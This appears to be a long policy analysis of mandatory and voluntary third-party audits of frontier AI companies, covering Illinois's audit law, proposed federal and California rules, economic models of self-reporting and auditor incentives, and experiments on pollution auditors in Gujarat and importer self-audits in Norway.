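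Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first report. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance, and describe the methods and information used. The lead auditor must sign the report.

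The Act requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did. The auditor should report a skipped test if the omission is material. But, as with ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor could object that a test was too easy only if the framework said how hard it should be. A vague framework therefore makes a clean report easier to get.

The Illinois Act limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", although Latham & Watkins and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, both describe it as covering compliance with the Act. That section includes the framework, the release reports, the summaries of internal-use risk and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report incidents to the state and the whistleblower rules are in other sections. An auditor could still look at some of this, because the framework must explain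 how the company identifies and responds to incidents, but nobody has to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. Yet Illinois may accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own only if, among other conditions, that law requires independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting.

The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The auditor must also disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit. These rules exclude the most obvious forms of influence, but the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The Act doesn't license auditors, make developers rotate them, or expressly stop an auditor from selling the same client other services. Its penalties apply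 to developers, so an auditor who signs a report that falsely clears a developer could be held liable only under some other law, if at all.

The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The Act doesn't expressly mention interviewing staff or running the model. A good auditor would ask for both, and could describe a refusal in the methods section. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking and copying.

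Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Act also describes the report these officials receive on request as redacted. However, it exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected that officials might sometimes have one. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. An investigator could therefore obtain the auditor's full findings later, but the Act has no similar rule for the test records behind them.

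The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Violations include failing to have an audit and failing to follow the framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Developers may worry more about publicity. A bad audit isn't itself an offence, but a published report of a serious deviation would show the attorney general what to investigate.

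California legislators have proposed other ways to organise outside checks. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This protection is a strong incentive to seek certification, but it makes an undeserved certificate more harmful because the certificate could weaken a victim's claim. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, providing some of the auditor oversight that the Illinois law lacks.

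### Washington: a stalled bill and voluntary commitments

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would set uniform national requirements that depend on the developer's size, including model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the sponsors took the bill from a larger package, the Great American AI Act.

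OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported the audit proposal in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had backed state AI laws before but never a federal requirement of this kind. However, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September. At the end of the month, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse and President Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

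Duball was reporting on a stopgap pact, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed after a meeting with Trump. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, submit to independent assessment, and have an independent board committee review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start.

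The September text had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

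A company could therefore meet the audit deadline by signing a contract. It is also due to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to exist, so the auditor may at first have little to measure the company against. An auditor hired early could help make the standards specific enough to check, but would then be judging rules it had helped write. The commitments could still produce outside audits well before Illinois requires them, if the companies follow through and publish the results.

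### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Company frameworks also differ in what they ask outsiders to judge. Anthropic's earlier policies provided for outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, similar to the Illinois audit. The 2026 version added outside comment on Risk Reports, in which reviewers can assess whether the tests justify the conclusion that a model is safe enough. The SOC 2 evaluations cited in OpenAI's framework address neither question. A company that wanted to give outsiders good evidence that it follows its procedures and that its safety conclusions are justified would need both kinds of review and some independent testing.

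Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to make such reviews comparable. The levels run from 1 to 4, and at higher levels reviewers take less of the company's account on trust.

- Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The auditors see some non-public information but have to assume that the company is broadly honest about what it shows them and what it leaves out.
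- Level 2 gives auditors more access and more time, and extends to how the company as a whole manages risk. They can compare documents, staff accounts and systems with one another, though a well-organised deception could still succeed.
- Level 3 moves towards continuing checks and leaves fewer important claims without independent verification.
- Level 4 is continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

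Brundage and colleagues treat level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The highest levels depend on technical tools that still need development, such as ways to prove which model is running on a server without exposing its weights. An audit in which the auditor reads selected papers on the company's premises would rank near the bottom of this scale, while one with staff interviews and repeated tests could rank higher. The Illinois Act doesn't include such a scale and would accept both, so readers will have to check the methods section to tell them apart.

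### Arguments over mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that self-reporting is weak because the company decides what to test, record and publish, and has a commercial reason to release the model. According to MultiState, California's working group on frontier AI recommended third-party audits because it considered transparency and independent risk assessment essential to aligning commercial incentives with public welfare. Duball mentions a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An auditor who could read internal messages might find such warnings, but the public summaries that SB 53 requires probably wouldn't include them. Cooley adds that audits can find weaknesses before they lead to lawsuits and can raise confidence among customers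 and investors.

Confidentiality is a common objection to outside audits. An auditor may learn how a model was trained, how its safeguards fail or where its weights are stored, and every additional person with access could leak this information or become a target for hackers. Illinois addresses this by allowing review on the developer's premises and limits on copying. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies adapt the procedures they already use when outsiders test their models. These measures are reasonable, but an auditor who can't keep copies will find it harder to defend a finding that the company disputes, and nobody can easily check the audit later.

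The complaint about cost is weaker for this group of companies. The Illinois audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to meet most of the law's other requirements with modest adjustments. Costs could grow if several states each required their own audit. Illinois's provision for accepting a federal equivalent is meant to avoid this duplication, but it applies only if a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires audits. The White House commitments are unlikely to qualify because they don't require anything.

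There may also be too few people qualified to do the audits. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. They suggest that firms experienced in cybersecurity or SOC 2 audits could learn AI safety by 2028. A legal requirement gives these firms more reason to invest in training than voluntary audits have. But SOC 2 experience would help little in judging whether a test of biological knowledge was sound. Illinois lets a firm show its competence partly through experience of hiring technical experts, so the quality of an audit may depend on which contractors the firm hires.

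Critics fairly call the standards immature. The Illinois Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed the established standards largely for financial statements, and they don't explain how to decide whether a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable. An auditor can instead use the developer's framework as the criterion, and regular audits should help common standards to develop. Until then, clean reports on different companies will not mean the same thing. But if audits waited for common standards, auditors would gain no experience in the meantime.

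A more serious worry is box-ticking, where a company produces tidy paperwork for the auditor but makes its real decisions elsewhere. Cooley replies, in effect, that AI audits have to go deeper than ordinary compliance work because auditors must evaluate judgements about model safety and whether safeguards are effective. That would be a good audit, but the Illinois text mainly requires auditors to assess compliance and internal controls. An ambitious auditor could use the requirement to review the "adequacy of mitigations" to examine the safeguards themselves, though a cautious one could just check that a review meeting took place. The EU Code's external testing addresses this problem better, because an evaluator who runs the model gets a result that the company's paperwork can't supply.

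Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, supports the FRONTIER Act as a step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. The argument also applies to Illinois, because an auditor who arrives months after a release can examine only what the company kept, and the Act doesn't require the company to keep dated, tamper-evident test logs. Such a rule would cost little compared with the audit, and clinical trials provide a model.

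Audits also create legal risks that may discourage candor. Cooley warns developers that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider how legal privilege applies. The clinical trial guideline discourages regulators from routinely demanding sponsors' audit reports because of the same concern. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so they can fix problems first. This would be good for safety if the fixes are real, but the first public reports would then leave out gaps the company had already closed, as with the audits that Brundage and colleagues envisage.

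## What theory predicts about self-reports and paid auditors

A company that finds a skipped safety test in its own records can report it or keep quiet. Economists have modelled this choice for decades, along with the choices of the auditors that companies hire. Their models predict when self-reports and paid audits will reveal a practice gap, and simple arithmetic shows how much a clean report should change an outsider's mind.

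### When a company will report itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider a person or firm that has already broken a rule. If it confesses, it pays a fixed penalty, r. If it keeps quiet, the authority examines it with probability p and then charges a larger penalty, s. A firm that cares only about its average cost will confess if

r ≤ p × s

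If a firm has a 10% chance of getting caught and the fine is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation under Illinois's SB 315, staying silent costs it $100,000 on average. The firm will confess if confessing costs no more than that. If the authority fined firms the full $1 million even when they confessed, only a firm that was sure of getting caught would confess.

Reducing the fine to $100,000 for firms that confess leaves the incentive to break the rule unchanged. A firm that would gain $80,000 by skipping a test is still better off running it, and one that would gain $150,000 skips it with or without the discount. The authority saves the cost of examining firms that confess, and firms that dislike risk can swap an uncertain fine for a certain one. Self-reporting therefore makes enforcement cheaper, but any reduction in violations must come from the threat of examination.

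If examiners miss a share q of the violations in front of them, the most a firm will pay to confess falls to p × (1 − q) × s. In the example, that is $80,000 if examiners miss 20% of violations and $10,000 if they miss 90%. A government can't make up for weak inspection by relying on self-reports, because firms have less reason to report when inspection is weak.

Kaplow and Shavell advise that when violations vary in seriousness, the authority should most often examine firms that report no violation, and never those that admit the worst one, since they have nothing left to hide. Suppose the penalty is $100,000 for admitting the worst violation and $40,000 for admitting a lesser one, and the maximum for lying is $1 million. To deter lying, the authority would need to examine 10% of the firms that report nothing and about 6% of those that admit the lesser violation. A regulator that investigated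 only the AI companies that reported incidents would be doing the opposite, and would make it safer for companies not to report.

Kaplow and Shavell offer three reasons why real firms don't always confess. The discount may be too small, the firm may underestimate the penalty or not realise that it broke a rule, or it may know that its violation would be unusually hard to detect. Publicity can also deter confession. If news of a skipped test would cost a company $5 million in lost business, confessing costs $5.1 million, while staying silent costs an average of $600,000 (10% of the fine and the lost business together). Even waiving the whole $1 million fine would leave confessing more expensive than silence. Confidential reporting could make confessing cheaper, but then customers wouldn't learn about the problem.

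### When silence gives bad news away

Outsiders may still learn something from a company that keeps quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, but may say nothing or make a vague statement such as "at least three". Buyers know that the seller knows the number. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said so.

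*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this research, describes the same logic from the top down. The highest-quality seller discloses first to stand out from the rest. The second best is then the best of those still silent and has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is left. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI safety, governments wouldn't need to require disclosure, because customers could treat every missing test result as a bad one.

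Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, but points out the strong assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can rarely verify this about an AI company, which may have run hundreds of tests they have never heard of.

Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, sellers with bad news can hide among sellers who have no news, as Asseyer and Weksler explain in *Certification Design with Common Values* (2024). Suppose companies' scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with 100 the safest, and outsiders know only that half of the companies have run it. A silent company might have a bad score or no score at all, so outsiders assume it would score the average for those two groups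 combined. Any company that scored below that average does better by staying silent. The cut-off works out to about 41, so roughly four in ten of the companies that ran the test hide the result. If outsiders knew that 90% of companies had run it, the cut-off would drop to about 24.

The cut-off therefore depends on what outsiders know about which records exist. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. An AI company gives outsiders similar knowledge when it publishes a list of the tests it will run before every release. If a result is missing, they can reasonably suspect that the company skipped the test or disliked the score. They would not have this reason for suspicion if the company had promised only "appropriate evaluations."

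Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the data, and finds that the salesman shows the most favourable items. A sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. Real people may be more trusting. In a laboratory game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers of AI services seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a company left unpublished.

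Mandatory disclosure, the obvious remedy, can discourage testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all. California's SB 53 carries some of this risk, because a company that does not assess the internal use of its models has nothing to send the state. Requiring both the test and the disclosure avoids the problem.

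### Why a paid auditor may keep quiet

An outside auditor could find records that a company would rather hide. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. Under this definition, an auditor who finds 80% of breaches and reports half of those reports only 40% of all breaches. Training and access to documents improve an auditor's chance of finding a breach, but may not make the auditor any more likely to report it.

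The second step is weak because the client chooses the auditor and can choose another next year. An auditor who already knows a client's systems can do the next audit more cheaply than a newcomer could, so later years tend to be more profitable. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $200,000 a year from a client for five more years, and believes that reporting a breach would end the relationship. Reporting it would then cost the auditor $1 million. If a false clean report has a 5% chance of coming to light, exposure would have to cost more than $20 million for honesty to pay better. Professional ethics may still keep the auditor honest despite this financial incentive.

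DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent because they have many clients and depend less on each one. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, noted that this might not protect the independence of the local offices that do the work. For each of the Big Five accounting firms, the largest client made up less than 0.2% of the sales the firm audited nationally, but the average client made up about 8% of an office's total. They tested whether auditors were less willing to warn that an important client might not survive the year, using 2,439 American companies with losses or negative cash flow. Auditors gave such warnings to 9.2% of these companies, and clients that were large for their office were more likely to receive one. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the auditors' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation, which are worse when a large client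 fails.

This is good evidence that fees don't always make auditors lenient, at least where investors can sue and a failed client makes the news. The evidence is indirect, though, because the study compares how strict auditors were with different clients and doesn't count the problems they missed. Researchers later tested the theory more directly in an experiment that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

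Certifiers can also benefit from a reputation for leniency. Dranove and Jin cite vehicle emissions inspectors, who may attract more customers by becoming known for easy passes. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* presents a model in which greater accuracy attracts good sellers but sometimes drives away bad ones, so a certifier worried about its reputation may choose to be less accurate. Competition improves accuracy when each seller approaches only one certifier, but can reduce it when sellers hold several certificates.

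Even an honest certifier may leave the public poorly informed. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a certifier maximizes its profit by setting a fee at which only some sellers buy certification. Sellers who get bad results can then withhold them and look like sellers who never bought certification. A regulator that wants the public to know more may prefer a less detailed certificate, because more sellers will buy and disclose it. In Asseyer and Weksler's examples, the simple Energy Star label covers 96% of the American dishwasher market, while only about half of US municipal bonds are sold with a detailed credit rating. Similarly, ISO certificates are much less detailed than full SOC 2 reports.

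### What a clean report is worth

An outsider who reads a clean report wants to know how likely it is that the company has a practice gap anyway. The answer depends on how likely a gap was before the report and how many gaps the method misses. If the method never raises a false alarm, then

chance of a gap after a clean report = (prior × miss rate) ÷ (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)

If 300 of 1,000 companies have a gap, a method that misses 90% of gaps gives clean reports to 270 of them and to all 700 companies without one. A company with a clean report then has a 28% chance (270 out of 970) of having a gap, barely below the original 30%. If the method misses only 20% of gaps, 60 companies with gaps get clean reports, and the chance falls to 8% (60 out of 760).

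| Chance of a gap beforehand | After a clean report, if the method misses 90% | If it misses 50% | If it misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 8% |
| 60% | 57% | 43% | 23% |

False alarms make a clean report less informative. If the method that misses 90% of gaps also wrongly flags 10% of the companies without one, it flags a tenth of both groups. This is no better than flagging companies at random, so a clean report leaves the chance of a gap at exactly 30%.

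The top row helps to explain a dispute about financial audits. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, conclude that American audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate, although the chair of the PCAOB had called a 46% deficiency rate in its inspections unacceptably high. Both can be right, because the accuracy of opinions is a poor guide to detection rates when errors are rare. If only 3% of companies had a material error in their accounts, an auditor who approved every set of accounts unread would be right 97% of the time. Nobody knows how common practice gaps are at AI companies, so a high proportion of correct clean reports wouldn't by itself show that the auditors were good at finding gaps.

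A second clean report helps if the two methods fail for different reasons. Two independent methods that each miss half of all gaps will together miss a quarter, which lowers the 30% chance of a gap to about 10%. But if two auditors read the same falsified test log, they will probably make the same mistake, and the chance stays near the 18% that one report would give. A company with several certificates may have had the same records examined several times.

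The calculation also changes if the company can hide unfavourable reports. Suppose a company with a gap hires three auditors, each with an independent 50% chance of missing the gap, and publishes only a clean report. It has an 88% chance of getting at least one clean report, and an outsider who sees that report should put the chance of a gap at 27% rather than 18%. Illinois limits this tactic by requiring developers to publish their mandatory yearly audit, but a developer can still look for a lenient auditor before hiring one.

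### How much a sample can reveal

Auditors often check a sample because a company has too many records to read. If a share d of the records deviate from the rule, the chance that n randomly chosen records include at least one deviation is 1 − (1 − d)^n. With 2% deviating and a sample of 25, the chance is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%, so a careful, honest auditor would find nothing wrong about six times out of ten. Reaching a 95% chance would take a sample of 149 records.

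The same sample detects common failures much more reliably. If 10% of records deviate, a sample of 25 will include at least one deviation about 93% of the time. If the sample contains none, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 11% of all records deviate. That may be good enough for closing former employees' accounts, where a late closure usually does little harm, but it is poor assurance for a safety step where one omission could matter a great deal.

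These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every deviation. An auditor who recognises only half of them has about a 22% chance of noticing anything in the 2% example.

Auditors can do better than random sampling if they know where to look. Suppose a company has 1,000 test records, 20 of which deviate, and all 20 are among the 100 records from the weeks before a rushed launch. A sample of 25 from those weeks would almost certainly include at least one of the 20. But the auditor first needs to learn about the rush, and is more likely to do so from staff interviews or internal messages than from the test log.

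### Where AI safety practice departs from the models

The firm in Kaplow and Shavell's model knows its penalty and its chance of being examined. AI companies know the maximum fines but have little basis for estimating their chance of paying one, because California's law is less than a year old and those of New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. The fines are also small compared with both the companies' potential gains and the potential harm to the public. Releasing a model a week early could easily be worth more than $100,000, the expected fine in the earlier example. If skipping a test created a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $10 million, ten times the maximum fine for a first violation. A company might then find it profitable to skip the test and confess.

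The models also assume that someone can establish whether a company complied. Buyers can count Grossman's apples when they open the box, but an AI company's customers can't check a score for biological weapons knowledge by using the product. Laws against false statements help only if someone can later prove a statement false. Many safety commitments are also vague, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company's safeguards were "adequate". A company that sincerely believed they were would see no violation to report.

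A company may run its tests without learning what a model can do. If it doesn't know about a problem, it cannot disclose it, even when self-reporting lowers the penalty and silence raises suspicion. An auditor who checks only whether the tests took place will miss every such problem, so if the chance of one was 30% before the audit, it is still 30% after a clean report.

Random sampling is poorly suited to model releases. A company may release only a dozen models a year, so an auditor can check them all. Even then, the auditor won't notice an untested model that the company left off its list of releases. There are enough test runs and access logs to sample, but the company updates its models and safeguards over time, so a clean sample from March is weak evidence about a release in September.

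Finally, the market for AI audits is likely to be small. The large accounting firms could lose one client with little effect on their income because they had thousands of others. A specialist auditor with four AI developers as clients, each paying the same fee, would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

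## Experiments with auditors, inspectors and self-reports

Reynolds and Francis could only compare how strictly auditors treated large and small clients. An experimenter can change who hires the auditor or who fills in the form, and then check separately what was true. Researchers have done this with factories in India, importers in Norway and taxpayers in Denmark, and computer scientists have tested website certifiers on an online shop with deliberate faults. None of these settings closely resembles an AI company, but the experiments show how many clean reports were false, which the theory cannot.

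### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme for mid-sized polluters, the plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and send their report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

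The court that created the scheme expected conflicts of interest and included several safeguards. Audit teams need scientific qualifications and must renew their certification every two years. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may audit the same plant for only three years in a row. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports. The licensing and rotation rules are stricter than Illinois's AI law.

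Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants under the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but proper visits and laboratory tests at a textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

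The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment, in 2009 and 2010, on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. They left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly placed the other 233 under a new one, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
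- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant. The fee was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges carried out unannounced backchecks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

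Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the usual system. The auditors there didn't know this might happen, and the results didn't affect their pay or their standing with the regulator. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

#### What the auditors reported

Under the usual system, the auditors' readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit 73% of the time, compared with 19% for the backcheck readings. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the backchecks showed that 59% did.

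The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who only wanted to protect dirty clients would have reported the clean ones accurately. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors wrote down a figure just under the limit, whatever the chimney emitted, because this was cheaper than measuring properly. Some plants that complied may therefore have had invented records too, and an outsider who later confirmed their compliance would have had no reason to suspect the auditor.

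Under the usual system, auditors reported about 84% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit, while about 56% of backcheck readings were within it. The difference, 29 percentage points, is the study's estimate of false reports of compliance. Under the new system, the difference fell by 23 points, or about 80%, to roughly 5 points.

If auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there, these figures imply that they caught about 35% of the readings over the limit under the usual system and about 86% under the new one. A clean reading was therefore stronger evidence of compliance under the new system.

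| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to backchecks | 44% | 38% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Chance that a reading reported as clean was over the limit | 34% | 8% |

Under the usual system, a regulator who knew nothing about a plant should have estimated a 44% chance of a violation for each pollutant. A clean audit reading should have lowered that estimate only to 34%. The regulator also seems to have given the audits little weight, since its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

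The evidence suggests that the new system changed how audit firms behaved, rather than attracting more honest ones. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution but did so, or reported what they found, only when the system gave them a reason to, so a test of their competence would not have revealed the problem.

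#### Why the four changes come as a package

The experiment can't show whether paying auditors from a central fund would be enough by itself, or whether backchecks alone would be, which someone designing an AI audit law would want to know. Each plant under the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and backchecks together, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately.

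The changes also depend on one another. Without backchecks, auditors could keep a higher fee as profit or return it to the plant as a discount. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would attract business even with occasional backchecks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little to take samples would still have to invent some of the numbers.

There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of two parts, accuracy pay and backchecks. Accuracy pay started only in the second year, and the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped at that point by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). There was no such jump under the usual system. This is consistent with the bonuses having their own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise their timing, so something else that changed between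 the years could have contributed. Backchecks may also have had their own effect. Auditors under the usual system became more accurate after a surprise backcheck at one of their plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

#### What happened to the pollution

To see whether plants responded to the more accurate reports, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits, whether or not the plants had submitted one. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

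The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 points, which could be due to chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator rarely punished small violations. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to cut its pollution, even if its auditor reported honestly.

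This is the only experiment here that measures the effect of a change in auditing on the harm the rules are meant to prevent. It suggests that better audits of AI companies would change their conduct only where someone acts on the findings. The White House commitments are voluntary, so publicity would have to take the place of penalties.

The pollution result is less secure than the result on reporting. A few plants under the usual system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including the same plants' earlier violations.

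#### How far the result carries

The 29-point figure may be biased as an estimate for all of Gujarat. Under the usual system, the researchers didn't pick plants for backchecks at random, but gave priority to those whose auditors also worked under the new system, so that they could compare the same audit firms under both systems. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and the worst polluters may have been among them. Pollution also varies from day to day, so a reading and a backcheck ten days apart can differ even if both are accurate. But differences of that kind should go in both directions, and the ones found were mostly in the plants' favour.

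Plants knew the audit dates in advance under both systems and could have run their filters harder on the day. An AI company could similarly tidy its approvals before a scheduled review. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might in time begin to collude with auditors.

Duflo and colleagues roughly estimate that the new audit system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, though they describe these numbers as far from definitive. The system would be harder to copy for AI, because an auditor has to spend months learning a developer's systems and few auditors can do this work. In the pollution experiment, there were about 40 audit firms to assign, and any competent laboratory can measure dust in a chimney. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer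 than a year. Random backchecks should be easier to copy, because a second team could rerun a sample of the evaluations that the first team had examined.

### Self-audits and visits in Norway

A company that reports on itself has a more direct conflict of interest than the outside auditors in Gujarat had. In 2007 the Norwegian environmental protection agency began enforcing its rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys, electronics and building products. It knew little about how well the nearly 2,000 importers on its list complied, and could afford to check only a small share of them each year. It chose which ones to check by lottery, within groups based on the type and size of firm, which created an experiment. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes the design and the results.

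The agency randomly gave some importers an on-site audit and others a self-audit. Both used the same form, about eight pages long, with questions on what the firm knew about the rules, which hazardous substances its products contained and how it handled waste. Self-audited firms filled in the form and posted it back, while a civil servant filled it in during each on-site audit. Agency staff then read all the forms and decided whether each firm had broken a rule. The firms didn't know they were part of an experiment.

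Between 2008 and 2010 the agency completed 114 on-site audits and 420 self-audits. It found at least one violation at 54% of the firms it visited and at 30% of those that reported on themselves. The lottery should have made the two groups equally likely to break the rules, so the 24-point gap must come from the way the agency gathered the information. Controlling for firm type and year widens the gap to 28 points. The later journal article, Telle (2013), also concludes that firms under-report violations in self-audits.

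On-site audits found violations at 80% more firms than self-audits did, so self-audits found them at 44% fewer firms. The working paper mistakenly describes this result as 80% fewer violations in self-audits.

If the civil servants' visits caught every firm with a violation, self-audits caught about 56% of them. A firm with a clean self-audit would still have had about a one in three chance of breaking a rule, almost the same as the chance that a clean reading from a client-chosen auditor in Gujarat was false. The comparison is loose, because one figure is for firms and the other is for pollution readings, and the civil servants surely missed some violations. Still, it does not support the common assumption that third-party attestation is always better evidence than a firm's self-report.

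A detection rate of 56% is higher than a cynic might expect. Many firms reported facts that showed they were breaking the law, perhaps because lying to the agency was a serious offence, while admitting a violation usually brought only a warning letter. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts this when the penalty for confessing is low. Some firms may also not have realised that their answers revealed a violation, since the agency's staff drew that conclusion. AI companies could be asked for the same kind of raw answers, such as the date of each test and each release, instead of a statement that they had complied.

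Telle calls the missing violations evasive reporting but accepts that some firms may not have known the rules, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. An importer that has never asked what is in a plastic toy can truthfully write that it knows of no banned substance, whereas a visiting official might ask to see the supplier's documents. The agency also didn't record how serious each violation was, so the self-audits may have missed mainly trivial problems or mainly serious ones. And since the study counts firms with at least one violation, a firm that admitted a small fault and hid a large one is counted the same as one that admitted everything.

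#### What an audit did to later conduct

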